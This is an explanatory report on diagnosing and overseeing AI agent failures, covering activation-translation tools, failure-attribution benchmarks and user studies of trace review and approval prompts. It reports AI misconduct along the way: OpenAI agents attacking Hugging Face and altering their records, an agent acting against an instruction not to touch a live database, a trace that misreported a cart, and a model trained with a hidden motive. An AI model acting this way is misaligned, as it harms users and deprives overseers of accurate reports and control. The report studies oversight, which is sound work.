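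Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one of the team's tools, which translates activations into text using two further copies of the model. One copy takes an activation and writes a description of it. The other receives only the description and produces an estimate of the original activation. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the squared distance between the estimate and the original. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached scores between 0.6 and 0.8, on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is a perfect match.

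The tool has already helped researchers correct an error. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or other languages. In one case, the tool's descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers then searched the training data and found prompts translated into English but paired with replies still in the original language. Asking the model why it had switched to Russian would have been quicker, but might not have led them to these mismatched examples.

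The researchers also tested whether the descriptions relate to what the model does next. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet, and the description of its activations at the end of the first line mentioned a rhyme on "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, converted the difference between the two descriptions back into numbers, and added it to the model's activations. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme to match.

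Results are more modest when nobody knows where to look. Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden motive and had automated auditors look for it. The auditors found it 12% to 15% of the time with the new tool, compared with less than 3% without it.

The descriptions can also be wrong, sometimes mentioning details that are not in the text the model was reading. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) reports incomplete and invented descriptions from this tool and a related one. An investigator can catch an invented quotation by checking the text, but cannot catch an invented motive that way. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for themes that recur across many descriptions and try to confirm them by other methods before trusting them.

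Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to the training method itself. A description passes if the second copy can rebuild the activation from it, so the description only has to identify the activation, as a library's shelf mark identifies a book without describing its contents. They argue that the tool therefore brings back the problem with written reasoning, where people mistake text produced alongside a process for a report on it.

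The Russian case and the couplet show that the descriptions sometimes carry more information than a shelf mark would. But the objection explains why better reconstruction need not mean better explanations, and there is some evidence that one can improve without the other. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether the tool could show that a hint had misled a model, or catch a model silently making something up. Performance improved on all their tests early in training, but further training made it worse on some.

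The tool also requires too much computation to use on a long agent run from start to finish, because it generates hundreds of tokens (words or parts of words) for each activation it describes. Someone first has to decide which step to examine. Lindsey's team uses such translations as the basis for monitors on Anthropic's live systems, but does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

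Users can't run such a check on most commercial agents, because they have no access to the model's activations. The company whose agent sent the email would have to ask the model's provider to investigate, and would need to have kept the exact text the model was working from.

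## Can the step that caused a failure be found afterwards?

A company that can't examine a model's activations can still search the trace for the step where the run went wrong. Researchers call this failure attribution. The company has to find that step to prevent a repeat. If the email agent leaked a customer's details because its query was too broad, rewriting its instructions for drafting emails will not fix the fault. The best methods of late 2026 find the exact step in about half the runs of a standard test, and much less often in long runs.

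### What counts as the decisive step

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) represents a failed run as a transcript H = (h₁, h₂, …, hₙ), where hᵢ is one agent's output at step i. The decisive step, e, is the earliest one whose error caused the failure. An attribution method takes the transcript and outputs a predicted step, ê. Step accuracy is the proportion of runs in which ê = e. Agent accuracy is the proportion in which the same agent acted at both steps, even if the steps differ.

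Whether an error caused the failure depends on what would have happened without it. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this by keeping the run unchanged up to step t, replacing the action at t with a correct one, and letting the agents continue from there. If they now succeed, the error at t was decisive, and the earliest decisive error is the root cause.

Suppose the company in our example splits the email task among three agents:

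1. The planner asks the data agent for the client's account.
2. The data agent queries the customer table and gets two customers' records.
3. The data agent looks up the client's email address.
4. The writing agent drafts an email that uses both records.
5. The writing agent sends it.

With a narrower query at step 2, the draft would have contained only the client's own details, so e = 2. A method that outputs "step 3" identifies the right agent but the wrong step, so it scores on agent accuracy and fails on step accuracy. An engineer who trusted it would waste time on an address lookup that worked. Agent accuracy doesn't help someone who uses a single agent, because there is only one agent to name.

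### The Who&When benchmark

Shaokun Zhang and colleagues introduced the standard test, Who&When, in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents, and each run is labeled with the responsible agent and the decisive step. An algorithm assembled the teams for 126 of the runs, which have at most ten steps each. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team, and average 52 steps, with a maximum of 130.

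Zhang and colleagues also tried three simple ways of using a language model as the judge: having it read the whole transcript at once, go through it one step at a time, or repeatedly halve the section being searched. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues reran all three with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026). Step accuracy was 15% to 22% on the generated runs and 5% to 14% on the hand-crafted ones. Jin and colleagues report that picking a step at random gets about 16% and 6%, so these judges were not much better than guessing.

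Newer models do much better with equally simple prompts. The five models Zheng and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, named the right step in 43% to 52% of the generated runs and 25% to 39% of the hand-crafted ones. Opus 5 named the right agent in 82% of the hand-crafted runs but the right step in only 36%.

### How the newer methods search

The consequences of an error often look worse than the error itself. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues describe a run in which an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12, landed on an irrelevant page, and then failed in its attempts to recover. A judge that looks for the most suspicious step will tend to pick one of those failed attempts, because the original click looked unremarkable.

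**Dependency search** deals with this by working out which steps relied on which. An ordinary trace doesn't record these links, so a language model has to infer them. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a team of agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. One agent retrieved a table at step 12, another used it to compare the rankings at step 16, and step 19 gave the answer as five instead of six. The table listed *Demon Slayer* in tenth place, but step 16 left it out and counted the film in eleventh place instead. Following the links back from the answer leads to step 16 as the source of the error, because the information it received was still correct.

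The links between candidate steps seem to make the final judge much more accurate. When Deng and colleagues gave it the same steps without the links, step accuracy fell from 52.7% to 40.2%.

As a precaution, the system in *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) first writes down how the task should go, using the instructions, the agents' roles and the failed answer, but not the steps in between. A run can be consistent with its own early mistake, so a judge that checks only for consistency may miss it. For suspicious steps, the system then labels whether a later step built on an earlier one, corrected it or never used it. It discards steps that could not have affected the final answer. For each of the three most likely remaining candidates, it checks whether correcting the step would have prevented the failure.

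**Intervention** means changing a step and running the agents again, which matches the definition most closely. Some systems replay a run with one action corrected, and others repeat the whole task several times and compare the results. This takes a lot of computing, and an agent that sends emails will send them again unless someone isolates it from the real mail server. Chance also affects the results, as it does in tests of explanations. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, point out that an agent may pass a test once and fail it the next time with no change to the system, so one successful replay is weak evidence that the correction fixed the failure.

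*SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) avoids replays by having a language model propose repairs and estimate whether each would have solved the problem. The method starts from the user's complaint. If the user objects that the agent used 40 where the configuration file gives 42, the method looks for the step that introduced the 40 and separates it from later steps that only repeated it. In a test on 50 runs from telecommunications work in which users had complained, it found at least one true cause in 47% of the runs, but on average only about a fifth of the steps it named were causes.

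**Learned localisation** replaces the judge with a program trained on earlier failures. Jin and colleagues feed the transcript to a language model, take its activations at each step, and train a second, much smaller model to identify the decisive step. They used about 1,500 failed runs and 1,000 successful ones. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that uses only the words and word fragments in each step, without a language model. It is trained by comparing the decisive step with the others in the same run, and takes about nine thousandths of a second per run.

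Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues need a collection of failed runs but no labels on their steps, apart from a small set for tuning. Their method gives each step i a score, S(i), for how unusual it looks. It then passes some of the suspicion attached to later steps back to the steps they relied on:

S̃(i) = S(i) + γ · B(i)

Here B(i) is a weighted average of the scores of all later steps. A later step gets more weight if the language model reading the transcript had higher attention on step i while processing that later step. The constant γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much B(i) affects the score of step i. In the wrong-click example, the failed recoveries would raise the score of step 12. On the generated runs, this adjustment raised step accuracy from 39% to 48%.

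Zheng and colleagues argue that a model's activations often indicate the decisive step even when its answer does not. When prompted directly, a small Qwen model identified the right step in at most 14% of the generated runs, but a simple classifier reading its activations found the step in 48%. The classifier was trained on labelled examples that the model had not seen, so the gap probably overstates how well the model itself had identified the step internally.

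### How often they succeed

The table gives step accuracy on Who&When.

| Method | Generated runs | Hand-crafted runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the 2025 prompts, rerun by Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues | 15–22% | 5–14% |
| Five 2026 models with a simple prompt, Zheng and colleagues | 43–52% | 25–39% |
| Dependency search, Rafi and colleagues | 46.0% | 29.1% |
| Hypothetical repairs, Jiang and colleagues | 40–52%, depending on the model | 22–31% |
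| Learned localisation, Jin and colleagues | 45.4% | 33.3% |
| Learned localisation, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues | 47.6% | 34.5% |
| Dependency search, Deng and colleagues | 52.7% over all 184 runs | |

The last row shows the best result. Rafi and colleagues' two figures would average about 41% over the same 184 runs. Smaller differences mean little, because the researchers used different language models and some tested on only part of the benchmark. Zheng and colleagues' percentages are consistent with a test set of 28 hand-crafted runs, in which each correct answer adds 3.6 percentage points. Jiang and colleagues tried their method with five models and found no clear link between a model's general ability and its accuracy on this task.

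The length of the run matters more. The method from Deng and colleagues found the decisive step in 46% of runs with 11 to 32 steps, but in only 17% of runs with 33 to 130. According to Anthropic's figures, a typical Claude Code session has about forty actions, which would put it in the harder group if each action counts as a step.

Counting near misses as correct makes the results look better than they are. Deng and colleagues' method came within three steps of the right answer in 72% of runs. But the same language model came that close in 69% when they gave it the whole transcript and asked which step caused the failure. In a run of ten steps or fewer, a guess near the middle is within three steps of most of the other steps.

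Some much higher scores come from Who&When Pro, a larger benchmark in which researchers planted the errors. The program from Duan and colleagues found the exact step in 91% of those runs, but in only 27% of the 218 runs in TraceElephant, where agents made the errors unprompted. TraceElephant's runs are also longer, at about 27 steps compared with six in Who&When Pro. But the program found the step in only 37% of Who&When's generated runs, though these average about nine steps. It had far fewer examples to learn from there, which may explain some of the drop, but planted errors are probably also easier to spot.

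A trained program may also work poorly on runs from agent software that was not in its training data. When Duan and colleagues tested theirs on such runs, it found the step that caused the failure in 49.0% of those with planted errors, slightly below the 49.4% it would have scored by always choosing the last step.

Even so, diagnoses that are often wrong can help developers. Deng and colleagues used their diagnoses to revise the written guidance that agents follow on spreadsheet tasks. With the revised guidance, agents solved 6 to 15 percentage points more of the 100 test tasks than with guidance based on an existing diagnostic method. A developer who combines lessons from a hundred runs can tolerate many mistakes, but someone investigating a single leaked email has only one diagnosis, which may well be wrong.

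### Whether fuller traces help

Many traces record each agent's output but not the input it was given. TraceElephant, built by Chen and colleagues, includes the input for every step. Zheng and colleagues report that Chen's team found complete traces can make failure attribution substantially more accurate. Yue's case, for example, would be hard to settle without the agent's saved input.

Much of the later work has not used this advantage. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues removed the extra text so that the runs would match the format of those in Who&When. Their scores on TraceElephant, between 23% and 43%, therefore don't show what a full trace makes possible.

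Too much text can also make a method less accurate. Deng and colleagues raised accuracy from 45% to 53% by splitting long runs into segments and analysing each in full alongside summaries of the rest. In tests by Duan and colleagues, a program that had already chosen a step identified the type of error more accurately from that step's text than from the entire trace. Supplying the correct answer to the task made surprisingly little difference. On the generated runs, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues' method did slightly worse with the answer, and the strongest rival method gained about one point.

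### When no single step is decisive

The definition assumes that correcting one action would have saved the run. If two agents make separate mistakes and either is enough to spoil the result, the run still fails when only one is corrected, so neither step meets the definition. Rafi and colleagues therefore define a decisive set, the smallest group of steps that would have to be corrected together, although they concentrate on cases where one step is enough. An error may also be an omission. If no agent checked the draft for other customers' details, the transcript contains no step where the check went wrong. Jiang and colleagues allow for this by including missing actions among the possible causes their method can identify.

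It can also be unclear what counts as an error. In the five-step example, the planner could have prevented the leak at step 1 by asking for one record only. Whether its vaguer request was a mistake depends on how careful a planner should be. Someone else might blame step 4, because the writing agent had a stranger's details in its input and used them. The definition gives priority to the earliest error, but it doesn't settle which actions are errors. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues describe the labels on individual steps as often ambiguous, and Who&When Pro accepts more than one answer for some runs. Some of the answers marked wrong in the scores above may therefore be defensible.

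The most useful correction may be to something outside the transcript. An administrator gave the email agent access to the whole customer table long before the run began, so that decision is not one of the steps h₁ to hₙ. The same is true of the misconfigured role at Amazon and the single database that Replit's apps used for both testing and live data. A method that has to choose a step will select something an agent did, even when changing a setting would be the better fix.

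### An expert investigation at OpenAI

An inquiry in the summer of 2026 shows how much work a serious reconstruction can take. In July, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an online repository for AI models and datasets. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the work went.

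Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They accepted no payment, but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI could redact anything not already public. METR states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted in its report.

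The researchers worked from incomplete records, some of which the agents had altered. For the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI supplied a much broader set for the third visit, and METR revised its account considerably as the evidence grew. To estimate what was still missing, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on their main message board. The transcripts did not include times for individual actions, so the researchers reconstructed approximate times and checked them against exact times for 20 actions.

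Three people could not read that much material in six days, so they delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One of these agents missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, so they may have made those agents' conduct sound more innocent than it was. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models involved in the incident, and METR could not rule out that it had given misleading analysis, though the researchers saw no specific case. METR believes that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that the work would have been impossible in six days without AI.

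The inquiry produced a detailed sequence of events and recorded the reasons the agents gave. Its agreed scope did not include how the behaviour had arisen in training or how to correct it. OpenAI would also need to know both to prevent another incident.

### What a user can do with one trace

An ordinary user has one run, no labelled examples, no access to activations and usually no safe way to replay the task. Pasting the trace into a capable chatbot is still worth trying. Going by Zheng and colleagues' results, it will identify the right step about half the time for short runs and about a third of the time for long ones. The user should ask for several candidate steps and check each against the trace.

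It may be quicker to start from the visible damage and work backwards, as Jiang and colleagues do. The recipient of the email complained about details belonging to another customer. The employee can search the trace for the other customer's name and find that it first appears in the result of the query at step 2. The employee can then check whether the agent asked for too much or the database returned something it shouldn't have. This takes a few minutes and no special tools. It works well when an agent has copied a wrong name, number or file from one step to the next, but there is nothing to search for when the agent has left something out.

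The user may not need to find the exact step right away, since a rollback can restore lost data without it, as it did for Lemkin. If no step in the trace looks wrong, the cause may be a permission or default setting, and the user will have to ask whoever runs the agent to check.

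## Do people notice an agent's errors when they are shown its steps?

Failure attribution starts once someone knows that a run has failed. The leaked email was discovered because its recipient complained. Many errors produce an answer that looks fine, so the user can catch them only by reviewing the agent's work. In most experiments so far, people who did this missed between a third and two-thirds of the errors.

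### The aquarium tickets

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system in which an agent operates a web browser. Users see the agent's plan, a line of text for each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. They can also edit the plan, take over the browser, and approve or refuse irreversible actions.

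In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology company gave the agent three tasks to run at the same time. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets for four visits. The family had two adults and two children, aged five and two. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. The most common cause, in six attempts, was that the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed the estimate but still got the wrong answer.

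The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, because the aquarium's website shows resident prices only to visitors who tick a box. Two participants noticed this, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. The researchers accepted the default as correct unless a participant had specified otherwise, so the count of ten wrong answers is lenient.

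This example uses invented prices to show how much such an assumption can matter. Suppose a family pass costs $340 and the two-year-old gets in free. The agent opens the official site, finds the pass and day prices, multiplies the day prices by four visits, and calculates the difference.

| Day prices the agent used (invented) | Four visits | Saving with the pass |
|---|---|---|
| Non-resident: adults $40, child $30 | $440 | $100 |
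| Non-resident, with the child's price guessed at $20 | $400 | $60 |
| Resident: adults $30, child $20 | $320 | −$20 |

If the family lives in Seattle, the pass loses them $20, but the agent reports a saving of $100. Someone who checks that run line by line will find an official source, real prices and correct arithmetic. No line shows the decision to use non-resident prices, because the agent made that decision by leaving a box unticked.

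The text of a trace can also be false. One participant asked the agent to add garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The log recorded three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

### Flowcharts, citations and checklists

In the second study, 12 employees judged answers that the agent had already produced. Eight of them had taken part in the first study. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues replaced the long trace with one of three summaries, though participants could still open the full version:

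- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order.
- The cited summary was a short text with phrases that linked to screenshots.
- The specification listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, followed by the assumptions the agent had made.

Each participant saw two wrong answers and one right answer with each design.

| Display | Correct judgements on wrong answers | Correct judgements on right answers | Average time per task |
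|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The percentages for wrong answers correspond to only 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23, so the specification's lead is less clear than it looks. Each design also had its own set of tasks, and the flowchart's may have been harder. People spent longest with the specification and went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations. They may have caught more errors because they looked for longer. Several found the checklist confusing because it was separated from the sequence of events.

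### Faster checking and more confidence

For the third study, the researchers built an interface around the specification and compared it with a copy of the ordinary Magentic-UI display. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking it took the user to the relevant line of the trace and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with each interface. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

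Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the results as Hedges' g, which measures the size of a difference against the ordinary spread of the results:

g = J · (M₁ − M₀) / SD

M₁ is the average with the new interface and M₀ the average with the old one. SD is the standard deviation, roughly how far a typical result lies from the average, and J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples. For example, participants who correctly identified a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the old. Dividing the difference of −41 seconds by a standard deviation of about 62 gives −0.67, and multiplying by J gives −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

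Accuracy rose only slightly with the new interface, from 72.9% to 77.1% (g = 0.18), or from 35 correct judgements out of 48 to 37. The averages in the paper imply that participants identified 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, and that the gain came entirely from rejecting two fewer right answers with the new one.

When participants accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new interface, rating their confidence at 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the old one (g = 0.85). The green ticks may have contributed to this. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand but followed the agent's own account, so if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the participant saw a green tick beside it. Software that built the checklist from the same trace could easily repeat the error.

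These estimates are rough because so few people took part. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved in finding errors runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the true effect could be zero. The interval for misplaced confidence, 0.01 to 1.88, only just excludes zero. Across all answers, the new interface saved 12 seconds on average.

All the participants in the three studies worked for a large technology company and had some familiarity with agents, so other users might do worse. Some redid the task in the browser, which few people would bother to do at home, and this may have hidden a difference between the interfaces. The agent ran on GPT-4o in the second study and GPT-5 in the third, both old models by late 2026. Newer models would presumably make fewer of these mistakes, but people wouldn't be any better at spotting the ones that remain.

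### Why people miss errors in plain view

Half of the participants in the second study accepted at least one wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical", and another that he or she could have followed a similar process. But a sensible plan is weak evidence that the agent carried out every step correctly. A flowchart mainly shows the plan, which may be why it did worst.

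People also tend to check whatever is easiest to check. In the third study, nine of the 12 participants verified calculations, and several confirmed that the screenshots matched the text, while missing an error elsewhere in the run. In the aquarium example, the arithmetic is correct, so checking it would make the user more confident in the $100.

Reading every step takes too long, so developers check only a sample. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) went through 96 runs by web agents and marked the steps someone would need to check the answer. The runs averaged about 12 steps, of which only three were needed. The rest were page loads, scrolling, dead ends and failed attempts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* draws on interviews with 17 developers, 12 of them from one company. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes interviews with 17 developers who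 relied on spot checks and rules of thumb instead of full review.

A summary is quicker to read, but it can omit the detail that would reveal an error. For example, "Calculated the cost of four visits from day-ticket prices" is an accurate summary whether the agent found the child's price or guessed it.

Users may also change their minds about what counts as correct. One participant in the first study asked for all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, noticed that the agent had found only five of the six, and decided that five was "probably good enough". Three participants noticed that aquarium prices vary by day, and they disagreed about whether to use the average, the highest or the weekend price. A display can't mark such an answer right or wrong in advance, but it can show that the agent had to choose.

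A larger experiment suggests that people rarely know when they have missed an error. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete short programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but contained a hidden defect. Participants had been told that these checks covered only basic functions. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not fix it, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

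Time spent on a task was a better predictor of whether participants resolved the defect than their confidence was. They spent 10.8 minutes on average on the tasks where they resolved it and 5.8 on those where they didn't. Self-described beginners resolved 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so regular use may not teach people to check an agent's work.

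Feedback may help people notice errors. After three tasks, the participants saw how their solutions had actually performed, and their success rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Practice could also explain the rise, since everyone received the feedback. Seeing the agent's code fail the checks also seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The 1 of 11 result comes from just six people.

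### Displays that may help

Participants in the second Magentic-UI study wanted an overview with details they could open. Several newer displays work this way, and researchers have tested some of them on users.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the best result in *From Review to Reuse*. After an agent finishes a task, their software turns its trace into a graph, with a box for each step and lines for the data that passes between steps. Users can click on a box to see that step's input and output. Twenty people reviewed runs with and without the graph. They correctly judged whether the task had succeeded in 15 of 23 sessions with the graph, and in 7 of 23 with only the chat.

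The kind of error probably explains much of why a graph helped here when a flowchart did worst with Magentic-UI. In one of Wu and colleagues' tasks, the instruction mixed up which news articles should go to a chat channel and which to a spreadsheet. The graph showed articles going to the wrong place, and five of six people caught the problem with it, compared with one of six without it. In another task, the agent accepted an invented place name on a CV as a location in Europe. This error was in the content of a step, where a graph reveals little, and three of six people caught it with the graph, compared with two of six without it.

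Every run in this comparison contained an error, so a participant who distrusted everything would have got a perfect score. The study therefore can't show whether the graph helped people tell good runs from bad ones or just made them more suspicious. People who cross-checked different sources of evidence judged correctly in 17 of 23 sessions, while those who looked only at the output did so in 1 of 10.

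HANSEL, a system built by Zhang and colleagues, picks out the web pages an agent relied on, reopens them with the agent's search terms and filters still in place, and highlights the relevant passages. If the agent looked for apartments in the wrong town, the user can see the town in the search box and change it there. Fourteen people tried the system on eight tasks each, and had to supply the right answer if they thought the agent's was wrong. On tasks they got right, they averaged 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 seconds with an ordinary display of the answer, source links and steps. When the agent's answer was wrong, they submitted the right one 19 out of 28 times (68%) with HANSEL and 17 out of 28 times (61%) with the ordinary display, a difference that could easily be chance.

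As in the third Magentic-UI study, the clearer benefit was speed. That is still useful, because people who can check an answer in two minutes may check more answers. But faster checking won't help much if the display leaves out the page with the error, and HANSEL's automatic selection missed about 14% of the pages the researchers considered necessary.

Another approach is to generate an explanation from the trace itself instead of asking the agent for one, since an agent's own account may not be faithful. The system in Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, first splits the user's request into separate requirements. For each requirement, it then records three things at every step:

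- whether the agent's next action treats the requirement as settled
- whether the agent's own text contains support for it
- whether the results returned by tools contain support for it

The system records mismatches between the agent's behaviour and the evidence in a structured report, which a language model turns into a short narrative. If the aquarium agent guessed a price of $20 for the child, the report should show that no web page gave that price. The residency assumption would be harder to catch, because the family didn't mention residency in their question and the system might not list it as a requirement.

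Human raters found these narratives more faithful to the trace and more complete than those from a model simply asked to explain the run. The raters were judging the explanations, so the result doesn't establish whether readers would catch more errors. Vineis and colleagues say that detecting failures is not their main aim.

In *Identifying Necessary Transparency Moments In Agentic AI (Part 1)*, user experience researcher Yocco advises designers to show the points where an agent makes a judgement call and to hide routine events. He describes an insurance company whose agent logged more than 50 events for each claim. The design team replaced a vague progress message with three specific ones, about the damage photos, the police report and the policy. Yocco reports that this restored customers' confidence, but he offers no controlled test of whether they found more mistakes. Such a test would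 be useful because, in the third Magentic-UI study, confidence rose most among people who were wrong.

### Approving without reading

Many agents also ask for permission before they act, which gives the user a chance to catch an error before it does any damage. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its programming agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they can be critical when asked about the task as a whole. A plan may also give them more to disagree with.

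Anthropic therefore tested whether people would refuse a plainly dangerous request. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. At some point in each session, it replaced an ordinary approval prompt with one for a dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of that decline may come from differences between the testers who got through 50 prompts and those who didn't, but it fits what *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

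The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had a reason to publish a figure that made human review look bad, as it was about to replace most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But even if people blocked three times as many dangerous commands in their own projects, they would still approve more than half.

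People describe themselves as more careful than this. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. About 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default (some chose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. About 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If that is accurate, an overall approval rate is a poor guide to how people handle the requests that matter most. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

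Letting users write their own rules in advance may not solve this. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared such rules with approval of each action and with automated review. Salerno and colleagues report that when 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work, their own rules blocked less overreach than either alternative. Participants had chosen the rule "ask" for most kinds of action, so they still had to answer prompts while the agent was running, and they explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

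Prompts can also be hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt displayed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for instance, looks routine, but the script can contain anything. If the email agent had asked the employee to approve a command called "send_email", the employee would have had no reason to object. A prompt that listed the recipient's name above the names of both customers in the draft would at least have shown the error.

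## Is this a failure of the AI or of the interface?

Several changes might have prevented the email leak. A better model might have left the second customer out of the draft, and a better approval prompt might have let the employee spot the name before approving it. An administrator could also have limited which records the agent could read. The dispute over whether to blame the AI or the interface is largely about which change should come first and who has to make it.

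### The case against the AI

If the failure is the AI's, the model disobeyed an instruction, judged badly or misreported what it had done. The best argument for this view compares the agent with a competent employee. Lemkin had told his agent in capital letters not to make changes, and it later quoted the rule back to him. A programmer with the same access and instructions would almost certainly have left the live database alone. If Lemkin had asked about backups, the programmer would have looked for them or admitted to not knowing. If a person with the same tools would not have done the damage, the fault seems to lie in the model.

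The comparison works only if the agent has the same information as the employee. Yue's agent had lost her instruction to wait, so it is misleading to say that the model disobeyed her.

### The case against the interface

The classic argument for blaming the interface comes from aviation. *The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989) describes a China Airlines 747 whose outer right engine slowly lost power in 1985. The autopilot corrected for the pull to the right until it reached its limit. By then the crew had too little time to find the cause, and the plane dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it.

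Norman then imagines that the captain had handed the controls to the first officer instead. The officer would probably have said something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", and the crew would have started looking for the cause much earlier. Norman therefore blames the lack of feedback, not the automation. He suggests that designers leave feedback out partly because the machine doesn't need it to do its job. An AI agent can likewise finish a task without showing its user anything.

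In theory, the crew could have seen the problem, because an autopilot moves the same controls that the pilots use, and the control wheel had turned. But such a cue is easy to miss. In an informal simulator replay of a similar incident, the second officer didn't notice the wheel even though he had read the accident report. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, therefore distinguish the availability of data from observability, which depends on how much mental work it takes to interpret the data. A user who has a long trace available may still not notice that anything is wrong.

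Aviation researchers call the result an automation surprise, a term that Woods and Sarter take from *Automation surprises* by Sarter, Woods and Billings (1997). The crew expects one thing and the automatic system does another. According to Woods and Sarter, this is most likely when the system acts without having just been told to, its users don't fully understand how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. All three conditions applied to Lemkin. Like him, the pilots in their studies usually discovered the problem from its effects. They noticed the plane behaving oddly, and seldom learned of the problem from the displays.

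*Human Agency, Causality, and the Human Computer Interface in High-Stakes Artificial Intelligence* (Hattab, 2026) extends the argument to AI and predicts that "bad AI" will function as a bad user interface, or "bad UI". Hattab thinks people are in control only if they can form an intention, act on it, and see and understand what happened. An AI system makes this harder because its output is uncertain and because users don't know what it is doing or what will happen if they step in. He wants designers to replace the read-only "dashboard" with a "cockpit", where people can override the system, restrict it or make it try again. He would judge the design by whether the person and the system reach their goal safely together, not by how much the person trusts the system.

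Hattab reports no test of this proposal. It also relies on software that can model cause and effect in the system's field of work, and he acknowledges that current methods are not good enough.

### What the user authorised

Even a capable model with a clear interface can do something nobody wanted. Huang explains this by separating three levels: people authorise a task, the agent chooses the operations, and the harm appears in the outcome. In the email case, the task was to update a client on their account. The operations were a query, a draft and a message, and the harness permitted all three. The outcome was that one customer read another's details, which nobody had ever decided whether to allow.

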